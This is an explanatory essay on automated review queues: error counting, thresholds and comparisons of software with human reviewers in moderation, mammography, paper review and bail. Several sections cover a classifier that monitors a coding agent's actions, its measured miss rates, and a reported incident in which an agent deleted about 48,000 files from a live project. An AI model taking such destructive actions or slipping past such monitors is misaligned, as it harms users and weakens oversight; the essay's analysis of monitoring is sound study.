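# Automated review queues: why visible mistakes outweigh better average accuracy

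## How an automated review queue works and how its errors are counted

An automated review queue is a stream of cases that software scores and then clears, acts on or passes to a person. Social media companies use these queues for posts and accounts, and banks use them for card payments. Researchers are testing the idea on medical scans. The software decides most cases alone because few are harmful and there are far too many for people to review.

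In several tests, software has made fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Yet a single visible error, one that someone outside the review process learns about, can make an organisation's users, its managers, the courts or a government lose trust in it. The risk is greatest when the software lets a harmful case through. People disagree about whether this loss of trust is a bias or good sense, partly because they differ on what counts as a mistake and on which total number of cases to measure mistakes against.

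### One case, from upload to appeal

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes its moderation log, which makes its cases easier to follow. When a user uploads a photograph, Bluesky sends it to Hive, a commercial image classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual categories. Fixed rules then compare some of those scores with a threshold, the score at which the system flags a case. For self-harm, the threshold is 0.96. A photograph that reaches it gets a label, and by default other users see a warning before they see the picture.

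In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited 10.6 million labels that Bluesky applied in 2025. The self-harm label arrived after a median of about ten seconds, while the rudeness label, which moderators apply by hand, took 8.4 days. The auditors took Bluesky's flagging rules from code it published in 2024. The rules may have changed since, but they reproduced 92.6% of the flags when the auditors ran them on 336 labelled images. Users can appeal labels they think are wrong, and Bluesky's label for sexual themes in drawn art came about mostly because users appealed the classifier's mistakes and a moderator reviewed them.

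Many queues have two thresholds. Software clears every case that scores below the lower threshold and acts on every case above the upper one, and people review the cases in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyzes this design, assuming that the scores are true probabilities and that the human reviewers never err. Under those assumptions, harmful cases are wrongly cleared only below the lower threshold, and harmless ones are wrongly acted on only above the upper one. A post that scores 3% and goes through adds 0.03 to the expected number of harmful posts let through, and a post that scores 97% and comes down adds 0.03 to the expected number of wrongful removals. A wider band between the thresholds reduces both kinds of error but requires more reviews, so its width depends on how many reviews the operator can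 pay for.

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described much the same arrangement, in which the company's systems could remove a post when they rated a violation near-certain, and queued less certain cases for staff. Meta, Facebook's parent company, orders the posts awaiting human review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists similar stages for the company's products, from automated detection and user reports through human review to enforcement and appeal.

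Automated review can also cover an AI agent's actions, not just people's posts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each action taken by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and blocks those that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent asks the user to approve its actions by hand instead.

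*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes detection, review and appeals as parts of a longer cycle. The cycle begins with labelling the examples the software learns from and ends with audits, because a system can go out of date without anyone noticing as slang and social norms change.

### The four outcomes

Whoever reviews a case, a person or a program, the result falls into one of four cells.

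| | The case is harmful | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer flags it** | Catch (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The reviewer clears it** | Miss (false negative) | Correct clearance (true negative) |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer catches (catches divided by the sum of catches and misses). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (catches divided by the sum of catches and false alarms). The base rate is the share of incoming cases that are harmful, and it doesn't depend on who reviews them.

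To count a queue's errors, someone has to decide the correct answer in each case. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation* notes that in most language research, "accuracy" means agreement with a person, who has biases. Singh and colleagues had two annotators judge 2,000 Bluesky posts. The two agreed on 91% of them, and a third settled the rest. Of the posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude, the annotators found only 51% harmful. But most of those posts were replies, and the annotators saw them without the surrounding conversation, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been labelled correctly.

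Precision and recall also need different samples. To measure precision, Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 posts that already carried a label and judged 837 of them harmful, a precision of 83.7%. That sample could not include any misses, which are harmful posts without labels. To measure recall, they drew another 1,000 posts at random from all user posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27, a recall of 22%.

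Both figures are less certain than they look. The labelled sample held about 111 posts for each of nine labels, but pornography accounts for roughly 70% of the labels Bluesky applies, and the annotators agreed with that label every time. Weighting each label by its volume raises precision to about 95%. The recall figure comes from a small count, 6 out of 27, so its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 41%, and even 41% is low. Precision is easier to measure because the operator has a list of everything it flagged, and Meta's *Precision* describes an estimate that the company draws from such a list. Recall is harder because misses are not recorded until someone looks for them or comes across them.

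### Ten million posts

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, of which 100,000 (1%) break the rules. Its human reviewers can read only 1 million posts, picked at random, and they have 80% recall and 80% precision. Software can review all 10 million with 90% recall and 90% precision.

Human reviewers see 10,000 of the 100,000 harmful posts. They catch 8,000 and miss 2,000. Since 80% of their flags are correct, they also raise 2,000 false alarms. The other 90,000 harmful posts go through because nobody read them. The software sees all 100,000, catches 90,000 and misses 10,000. Since 90% of its flags are correct, it also raises 10,000 false alarms.

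| | People review 1 million | Software reviews 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 8,000 | 90,000 |
| Harmful posts missed in review | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful posts never reviewed | 90,000 | 0 |
| **All harmful posts that get through** | **92,000** | **10,000** |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The software makes half as many errors of each kind per post reviewed, and 89% fewer harmful posts get through. But the total number of false alarms rises fivefold, as does the number of harmful posts that are reviewed but wrongly passed. A spokesperson and a critic could therefore honestly cite different lines of the table without contradicting each other.

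Accuracy, the share of all posts that end up where they should, is not very useful here. The software scores 99.8% and human review 99.1%, but a platform that cleared all 10 million posts unread would score 99%.

Giving human reviewers a random million posts understates how well they can do. A sensible operator would have software rank the posts and give reviewers the top of the list. Ranking works fairly well even where automatic removal does not. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and ran hate-speech classifiers over them. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores.

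If the million posts that reviewers check included half of the harmful posts in the example, reviewers would see 50,000 harmful posts, catch 40,000 at the same 80% recall, and miss 10,000. The total getting through would drop from 92,000 to 60,000, but reviewers would now miss as many harmful posts as the software does. At any fixed recall, reviewers who see more harmful posts also miss more of them.

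The base rate matters just as much. In the example, the software wrongly flags about one harmless post in a thousand. If that rate and the 90% recall stay the same but the base rate falls to 0.29%, the share of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found hateful, the software catches 26,100 harmful posts and still raises about 10,000 false alarms. Precision falls from 90% to 72%, although the software has not changed. Precision was even lower in *RARE25*, a contest to build software that spots early tumours in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, which tested entries at a realistically low base rate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports that every team's precision stayed below 4% at the high recall the organisers demanded, so more than 24 of every 25 flags were false alarms.

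### Where to put the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. Where it should sit depends on what each error costs.

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the case does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FA. Clearing it does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of clearing is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

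(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule in a general form that assigns costs to correct decisions as well as errors. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, and the queue should flag even a post that is 98% likely to be harmless. Flagging posts exactly at this threshold produces 99 false alarms for each miss it prevents, which matches the operator's 99-to-1 weighting. Elkan's example is a large card payment, which a bank can be right to refuse even though it is most likely legitimate. In the ten-million-post example, 1% is also the base rate, so the rule flags any post that seems more likely than average to be harmful.

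The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the weights that a threshold implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same calculation, Bluesky's threshold of 0.96 for self-harm implies that a false alarm is 24 times as bad as a miss. Probably nobody at Bluesky believes that, since a false alarm only puts a warning over a picture. More likely, nobody did the calculation, or the 0.96 is not a probability.

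That second possibility is common. The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that 30% of the cases scored 0.3 should turn out to be harmful. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the gap between confidence and correctness in several language models working as moderators, and the average gap ranged from 13 to 37 percentage points. The model with the smallest gap also had the highest miss rate, so good calibration on average does not make a good moderator. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), *ResponseGuard*, a moderation model that outputs a label without reasoning first, was well calibrated, but the reasoning model it was compared with put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. An operator cannot tune a threshold on scores like that. Limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless cases left the reasoning model with about a tenth of its recall.

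When scores rank cases correctly but are badly calibrated, Elkan advises trying different thresholds on real data to find the best one. But when Tonneau and colleagues tried every threshold on their classifiers, none gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested, reached high recall only with very low precision.

The relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines which cases a person should review. Review helps most where the software's best guess has the highest expected harm, which is at the threshold, where flagging and clearing a case have equal expected harm. Muric and Minton show that if both errors are equally harmful, people should review the cases with closest to a 50% chance of being a real problem. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, they should review the cases near 1%, which most people would call obviously fine.

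### Whose costs?

In the ten-million-post example, the relative weights given to false alarms and misses matter little. Human review comes out ahead only if a false alarm is considered more than ten times as bad as a miss, and in that case reviewing nothing would be better still. The four cells don't distinguish a harmful post that a reviewer cleared from one that nobody read, and that distinction can reverse the result. If only the reviewers' own decisions count, human review does better at any weights, with 2,000 errors of each kind against the software's 10,000. Leaving false alarms aside, the software does better once an unread harmful post counts for more than about 9% as much as one that a reviewer cleared.

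When one reviewer has better recall and the other has better precision, people who agree on the error counts can still disagree about which reviewer is better, because they weight misses and false alarms differently. Suppose people and software both review the same million posts, 10,000 of them harmful. The people make 2,000 misses and 2,000 false alarms. The software, with its threshold set low by the operator, makes 500 misses and 20,000 false alarms. If both types of error count equally, the people do far better, with 4,000 errors against 20,500. If a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, the software does better, with a weighted total of 69,500 against 200,000. The two are tied when a miss counts as much as 12 false alarms, and the software is better at any higher weight.

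So whether a system "beats humans on average" depends on how each kind of error is weighted, and the weights are usually unstated. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to weighting both kinds of error equally. They also surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that more than half the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy. They note that using accuracy in criminal sentencing would equate a wrongful imprisonment with a wrongful release.

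The people affected may not all weigh errors the same way. In a survey for *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), 58% of respondents supported removing misleading results from searches and 30% opposed it. When the remedy was only to inform users that a result might mislead, support rose to 84% and opposition fell to 10%. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the remedy, even when the software and its precision are the same. A flag that sends a harmless post to a moderator wastes a minute of reading, while one that closes an account may take away somebody's income.

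Regulators have not settled the weights either. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the British regulator Ofcom, covers software that matches uploads against known intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom wants providers to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" but gives no figure for either. It also wants them to record how they struck that balance and review it at least every six months.

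## How automated reviewers compare with human ones

Weighting misses and false alarms only helps once someone has counted both for people and for software, and careful counts are rare. Three studies published in 2026 provide them for commands from a coding agent, mammograms and reviews of scientific papers. Software was clearly better than people at checking the coding commands, but those people were barely paying attention. Radiologists working with software found more cancers on mammograms than radiologists working without it, though this doesn't show that software alone is better than radiologists. On scientific papers, the best AI reviewer was wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of its criticisms were useful.

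### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code used to ask its users before it ran most commands. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have left that decision to an automated check, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Before the switch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

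The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also published the number of commands stopped only by the check (800) and only by the testers (6). The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
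| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review commands after the automated check would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers also became less attentive as a session went on. Those who met the dangerous command early stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show it. But the drop is large, and plausible to anyone who has clicked through a long series of pop-ups.

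One reason to discount the result somewhat is that Anthropic was testing its own product, and the same caution applies to Meta's comparison of its AI with human moderators. Another is that the testers were working on projects that were not theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a directory had been wiped. However, they knew that someone was watching, which ought to have made them more careful. Developers guarding their own code would have to be six and a half times as vigilant as the testers to match the check. Some probably are, but it is hard to believe that most are.

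The approval rate in real use is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. But if only 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which is more informative. People do push back when a question is infrequent and about something they care about, although they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

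The lack of data on false alarms is a bigger gap. Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment measured only recall, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but that figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false alarms.

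The miss rate also depends heavily on the cases tested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported a 17% miss rate on 52 risky actions from real sessions and a 0.4% false-alarm rate on everyday actions. The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used deliberately ambiguous tasks, which are harder to judge than plainly dangerous commands.

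### Reading mammograms with a radiologist still involved

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, commercial software in the AI arm scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

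Radiologists read every scan in both groups. The trial compared readings by two radiologists with readings by one or two radiologists using software, so it doesn't show how the software would have done alone. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking them.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected at screening and took 44% less reading work, an average of just over one reading per scan instead of two. But detecting more cancers doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed, and the researchers had to wait two years to find out.

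They were waiting for interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI-supported group and 93 in the standard group. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

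Interval cancers are only a partial measure of the cancers readers miss. Some were invisible or absent on the day of the scan, so no reader missed them. Other tumours are missed but grow slowly enough to go undetected until the next screening, so they are not counted as interval cancers.

HealthDay's "noninferior" describes the result better than AusDoc's headline, which credited AI with cutting interval cancers by 12%. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a preset margin, and they succeeded. They did not show that it was better on this measure. If the two methods were equally good and a coin toss had assigned each of the 175 interval cancers to a group, a gap of 11 or more would appear about two times in five.

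The evidence on sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is firmer. Sensitivity was 73.8% in the standard group and significantly higher with AI (p = 0.031), according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The other published numbers imply that it was about 80% with AI. If the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were the 26.2% that screening missed, then screening found about 262. AI-supported screening found 29% more, or about 338, and missed 82 interval cancers, so it found about 338 of 420.

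However, those 76 or so extra detections came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the rest were presumably tumours that a later screening would have found, and a few may never have done any harm. Early detection can still help a lot, and Lund University reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes in the AI-supported group. But sensitivity rises with every extra cancer detected, whether or not finding it helped the woman.

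These gains didn't come with more false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so each group had roughly 800 healthy women recalled for further tests. AJMC, a managed care journal, quotes the paper's lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying the results "potentially justify" using AI to relieve radiologists' workloads. Her caution fits the trial's design. The trial strongly supports replacing many second readings, but it doesn't support replacing the radiologist.

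### Reviewing scientific papers

No definitive test can show whether a review of a scientific paper is right, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, relied on expert opinion. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, and had three AI models review the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. All three models have since been superseded. They then split the AI reviews and the journals' own human reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms.

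Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating these reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one mattered, and then whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
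| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The middle column shows precision, the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were correct, and the best human beat every model on it. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 13.8% of its criticisms, compared with 7.7% for the best human. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often about something important, which raised their scores on the combined measure. There, GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the best human, and the other two models did not differ significantly from the best human.

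The combined measure is a share, though, so it doesn't reflect how many criticisms each reviewer made. The AI reviewers could make at most five per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could just as easily have helped, since a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the weakest. In total, the raters gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the best humans and 259 times to those by GPT-5.2. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human on 48.6% of papers and worse on the rest.

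An editor should therefore prefer GPT-5.2 for the highest share of useful points and the best human for the largest number of them. But the raters identified the best human only after the reviews were written. An editor choosing a human reviewer beforehand may get the worst one, and GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the worst human on 73.4% of papers.

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these papers, so the study could not measure how many each reviewer missed. Kim and colleagues instead measured how often reviewers raised the same points. They used another AI model to match the criticisms, after checking it against 164 pairs that people had labelled. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human raised, about the same as a second human did (26%). About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers raised, and the raters judged 82% of those correct.

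Adding more AI reviewers helped less than adding more people would. Two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two from different humans. Part of that difference may come from capping the AI reviewers' lists at five main problems, because such lists will overlap more than long ones that include typos. Even so, three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the humans' criticisms, although they pointed to 83% of the places in the papers that the humans criticized.

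Most of the AI reviewers' errors came from misunderstanding a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread over long papers and their supplements, and exaggerating minor issues. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers rather than replace them.

The ratings themselves are shaky. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but most criticisms were correct, so raters assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a different agreement statistic designed for such lopsided data, which gives a much better result (0.82 out of 1). The raters agreed only 60% of the time on whether a criticism mattered, and the AI reviewers' advantage comes largely from their ratings on that question.

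### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on September 25, had the word "allegedly" in its headline. Antipov (2026) then pointed out in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss. On September 27 TechRadar ran a second story, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), whose headline stated the deletion as fact.

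According to the developer, the agent was supposed to refresh a test copy of the project. It wrote a script to delete the old copy, which contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what was there. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, 7,332 of them from the old copy. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that this was the last of 11 repair jobs and that the first ten had gone smoothly.

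It is unknown whether automatic approval was on. Antipov, InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* all describe the incident without mentioning the approval mode. Automatic approval had been the default on several plans for about six weeks, so it may well have been on. But users could keep an older setting, and by Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off and no checks at all.

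So the story could be evidence of different failures. If the automated check was on and let the script run, software missed a harmful action. If the developer approved the script by hand, a person missed it. If all checks were off, the deletion went unreviewed, like the harmful posts that nobody read in the ten-million-post example.

In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files a program can touch) and no automatic review.

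Even if the check did miss the script, the incident would hardly change the estimate of its miss rate, because a reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands will allow some bad incidents. The loss of all 48,218 files also resulted from a single wrong action. Manual approval might not have saved them either. The paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and this script was meant for routine tidying.

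### What makes a comparison fair

To be compared fairly, people and software should judge the same cases or cases randomly assigned between them. Anthropic's experiment used the same cases, and MASAI used random assignment. Anthropic's other comparison did neither. From May to June 2026, the company looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically approved ones. The gap is large, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work. The figures also exclude sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

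A comparison of automated and human reviewers should use correct answers that come from neither group. If human verdicts count as correct, software can match people but never beat them. Human verdicts can also be very unstable. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model that agreed perfectly with one committee would therefore have seemed mediocre when measured against the other.

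MASAI has the best labels of the three studies because its interval cancers were identified by later diagnoses, regardless of what the first reader had thought. Many queues have no such later check on the cases they stop. Research on bail has the same problem, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Planted cases avoid the problem, since the experimenter knows which ones are dangerous, but they may be easier or harder to judge than real cases.

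The right human baseline depends on whom the system would replace. A system that will replace tired people clicking through prompts should be compared with those people. By that standard, Anthropic's testers may have been too careful, since they saw every request. In real use, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. For someone deciding whether to hand over a hospital's database, the relevant baseline is a careful expert, and the experiment didn't include one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but that advice is sound only if those people pay far more attention than the testers did. MASAI used an appropriate baseline because it compared AI-supported reading with double reading by radiologists, the practice it would replace.

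The comparison should also weight errors by severity. The testers and the check judged the same commands, so the 110 that both let through don't affect which did better. The difference lies in the 800 commands that only the check stopped and the 6 that only the testers stopped. Leaving false alarms aside, human review is better only if those 6 would have done more damage than the 800 combined, or on average more than 133 times as much each. That is unlikely but conceivable, since one command might overwrite a scratch file and another might wipe a company's only database. Anthropic published no severity scores for the planted commands, so outsiders can't check. Severity also depends on things that no reviewer controls, such as backups. The developer who lost 48,218 files would have lost only an afternoon if a current backup had existed.

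## Which errors come to light, and how hindsight affects judgement

Anthropic could count every miss in its experiment because its vendor had planted the dangerous commands. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of what the queue should catch. Users, managers and courts judge it by the errors they hear about, and they are much more likely to hear about some errors than others.

False alarms tend to surface quickly because somebody has a reason to complain. A user whose post disappears usually notices, knows what the post was supposed to mean, and can often appeal. Complaints give only a rough count of false alarms, since people also appeal correct removals, and many people whose harmless posts are removed never appeal. If a flag only sends a harmless post to a moderator who clears it, the author never finds out.

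A miss comes to light when harm follows and someone traces it back to the error, which can take months. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* followed up 18 cancers that doctors diagnosed after a negative screening mammogram. Eight were found because someone felt a lump, nine on extra MRI scans for high-risk patients, and one by chance on a chest CT. The median delay was 239 days. Without the MRI scans, half of these misses would probably have been found later or not at all, and the screening would have looked better than it was.

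Correct decisions mostly go unnoticed. When software removes a threat before anyone reads it, nobody can identify the person it protected. A holiday photograph that the software approves appears with no sign that it was checked.

### From misses to public failures

The expected number of misses that outsiders learn about is

visible misses = cases × base rate × (1 − recall) × chance of discovery.

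The first three terms give the number of misses, and the last gives the share that become public. Suppose outsiders discover 1 in 1,000 of the harmful posts that get through. In the ten-million-post example, the software makes 10,000,000 × 1% × 10% = 10,000 misses, so 10 become public. The human reviewers read only 1 million posts and make 1,000,000 × 1% × 20% = 2,000 misses, so 2 become public. Outsiders also discover 90 harmful posts that no reviewer read.

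| Harmful posts that become public | People review 1 million | Software reviews 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer had cleared the post | 2 | 10 |
| Nobody had reviewed the post | 90 | 0 |
| **Total** | **92** | **10** |

The total falls sharply, but the number of public cases in which a reviewer examined a harmful post and passed it rises from 2 to 10. A journalist can write that the platform's system checked the post and approved it, which makes the system look worse than if nobody had read the post. The software would need 98% recall to bring the number of such cases back to 2.

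The increase depends on which million posts people read. If those posts came from the top of a ranked list and included half the harmful ones, people too would miss 10,000 harmful posts, and 10 of those would become public.

The result also depends on the chance of discovery, which is invented here and may differ between people and software. If the software's misses were mostly borderline posts that upset few readers, and only 1 in 5,000 became public, the software would also have 2 visible misses. But people can blame review only if they find out that a reviewer cleared the post, which is easier when software has logged a score for every post.

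Outsiders who don't know the chance of discovery can't estimate recall from public failures. Ten visible misses could come from a system with 90% recall and a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery, or from one with 99% recall and a 1 in 100 chance. An operator can estimate the total number of misses by checking a random sample of the posts it cleared, then compare that estimate with the number that became public.

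### Outcomes that nobody can observe

In bail decisions, a judge's mistake can become public if a released defendant commits a crime, but nothing reveals the mistake of jailing a defendant who would have behaved well. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive well beyond criminal justice. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* warns that this imbalance in which errors are visible may push decision-makers towards harshness.

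Judges are hard to compare with software because, when the software recommends releasing someone whom a judge jailed, no record shows what that person would have done. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around part of this problem because courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

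Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and have the software choose 10 more to jail. They then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. The software selects only from people whose outcomes are known, so the researchers don't have to guess how the defendants jailed by the judges would have behaved if released.

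In one policy simulation, the software cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the software could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results count against the explanation that judges might have been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violence in particular or treating racial groups fairly.

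These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. Jailing fewer people, or the same number chosen differently, means releasing some people whom judges held, so researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in such missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. For example, a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data.

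Many moderation queues have a milder version of this problem, because an operator can reread a post it removed and decide whether it broke the rules. A queue that tries to predict what a person will do next is much more like a bail decision. An operator that reports a threatening user to the police may never learn whether the user would have acted. But if it doesn't report a user who then carries out an attack, the mistake becomes public, as happened after OpenAI did not pass a warning to police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

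### Judging a decision by its result

Once a miss is public, the people judging it know how the case turned out, which the reviewer did not know at the time. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for it in five experiments with students. They told the students the relevant odds so that the students could not infer from a bad result what the decision-maker had known.

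In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9% of the time. Otherwise they gave both the same rating, partly because they saw both versions and remembered their earlier answers.

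The example closest to a review queue concerns a missed cancer. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but raise a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. A positive result would raise her chance only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, so the test cannot change her treatment and the physician is right to skip it. On a scale from −30 to 30, students in the second experiment rated the decision to skip it at −1.0 when she turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer.

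That gap nearly vanished in the fourth experiment, when another group of students gave the same case ratings of −10.5 and −11.0. They disapproved of skipping the test whatever the outcome, and rated running the useless test well above zero. If people feel the same way about software, operators may face criticism for leaving out a check even when it could not have helped.

The fifth experiment measured willingness to delegate, which is closer to trust in a queue than a rating is. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate had chosen two decks of cards for both of them and that the draws had either won or lost. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The effect was strong among the students who changed their minds, but most students (67) did not.

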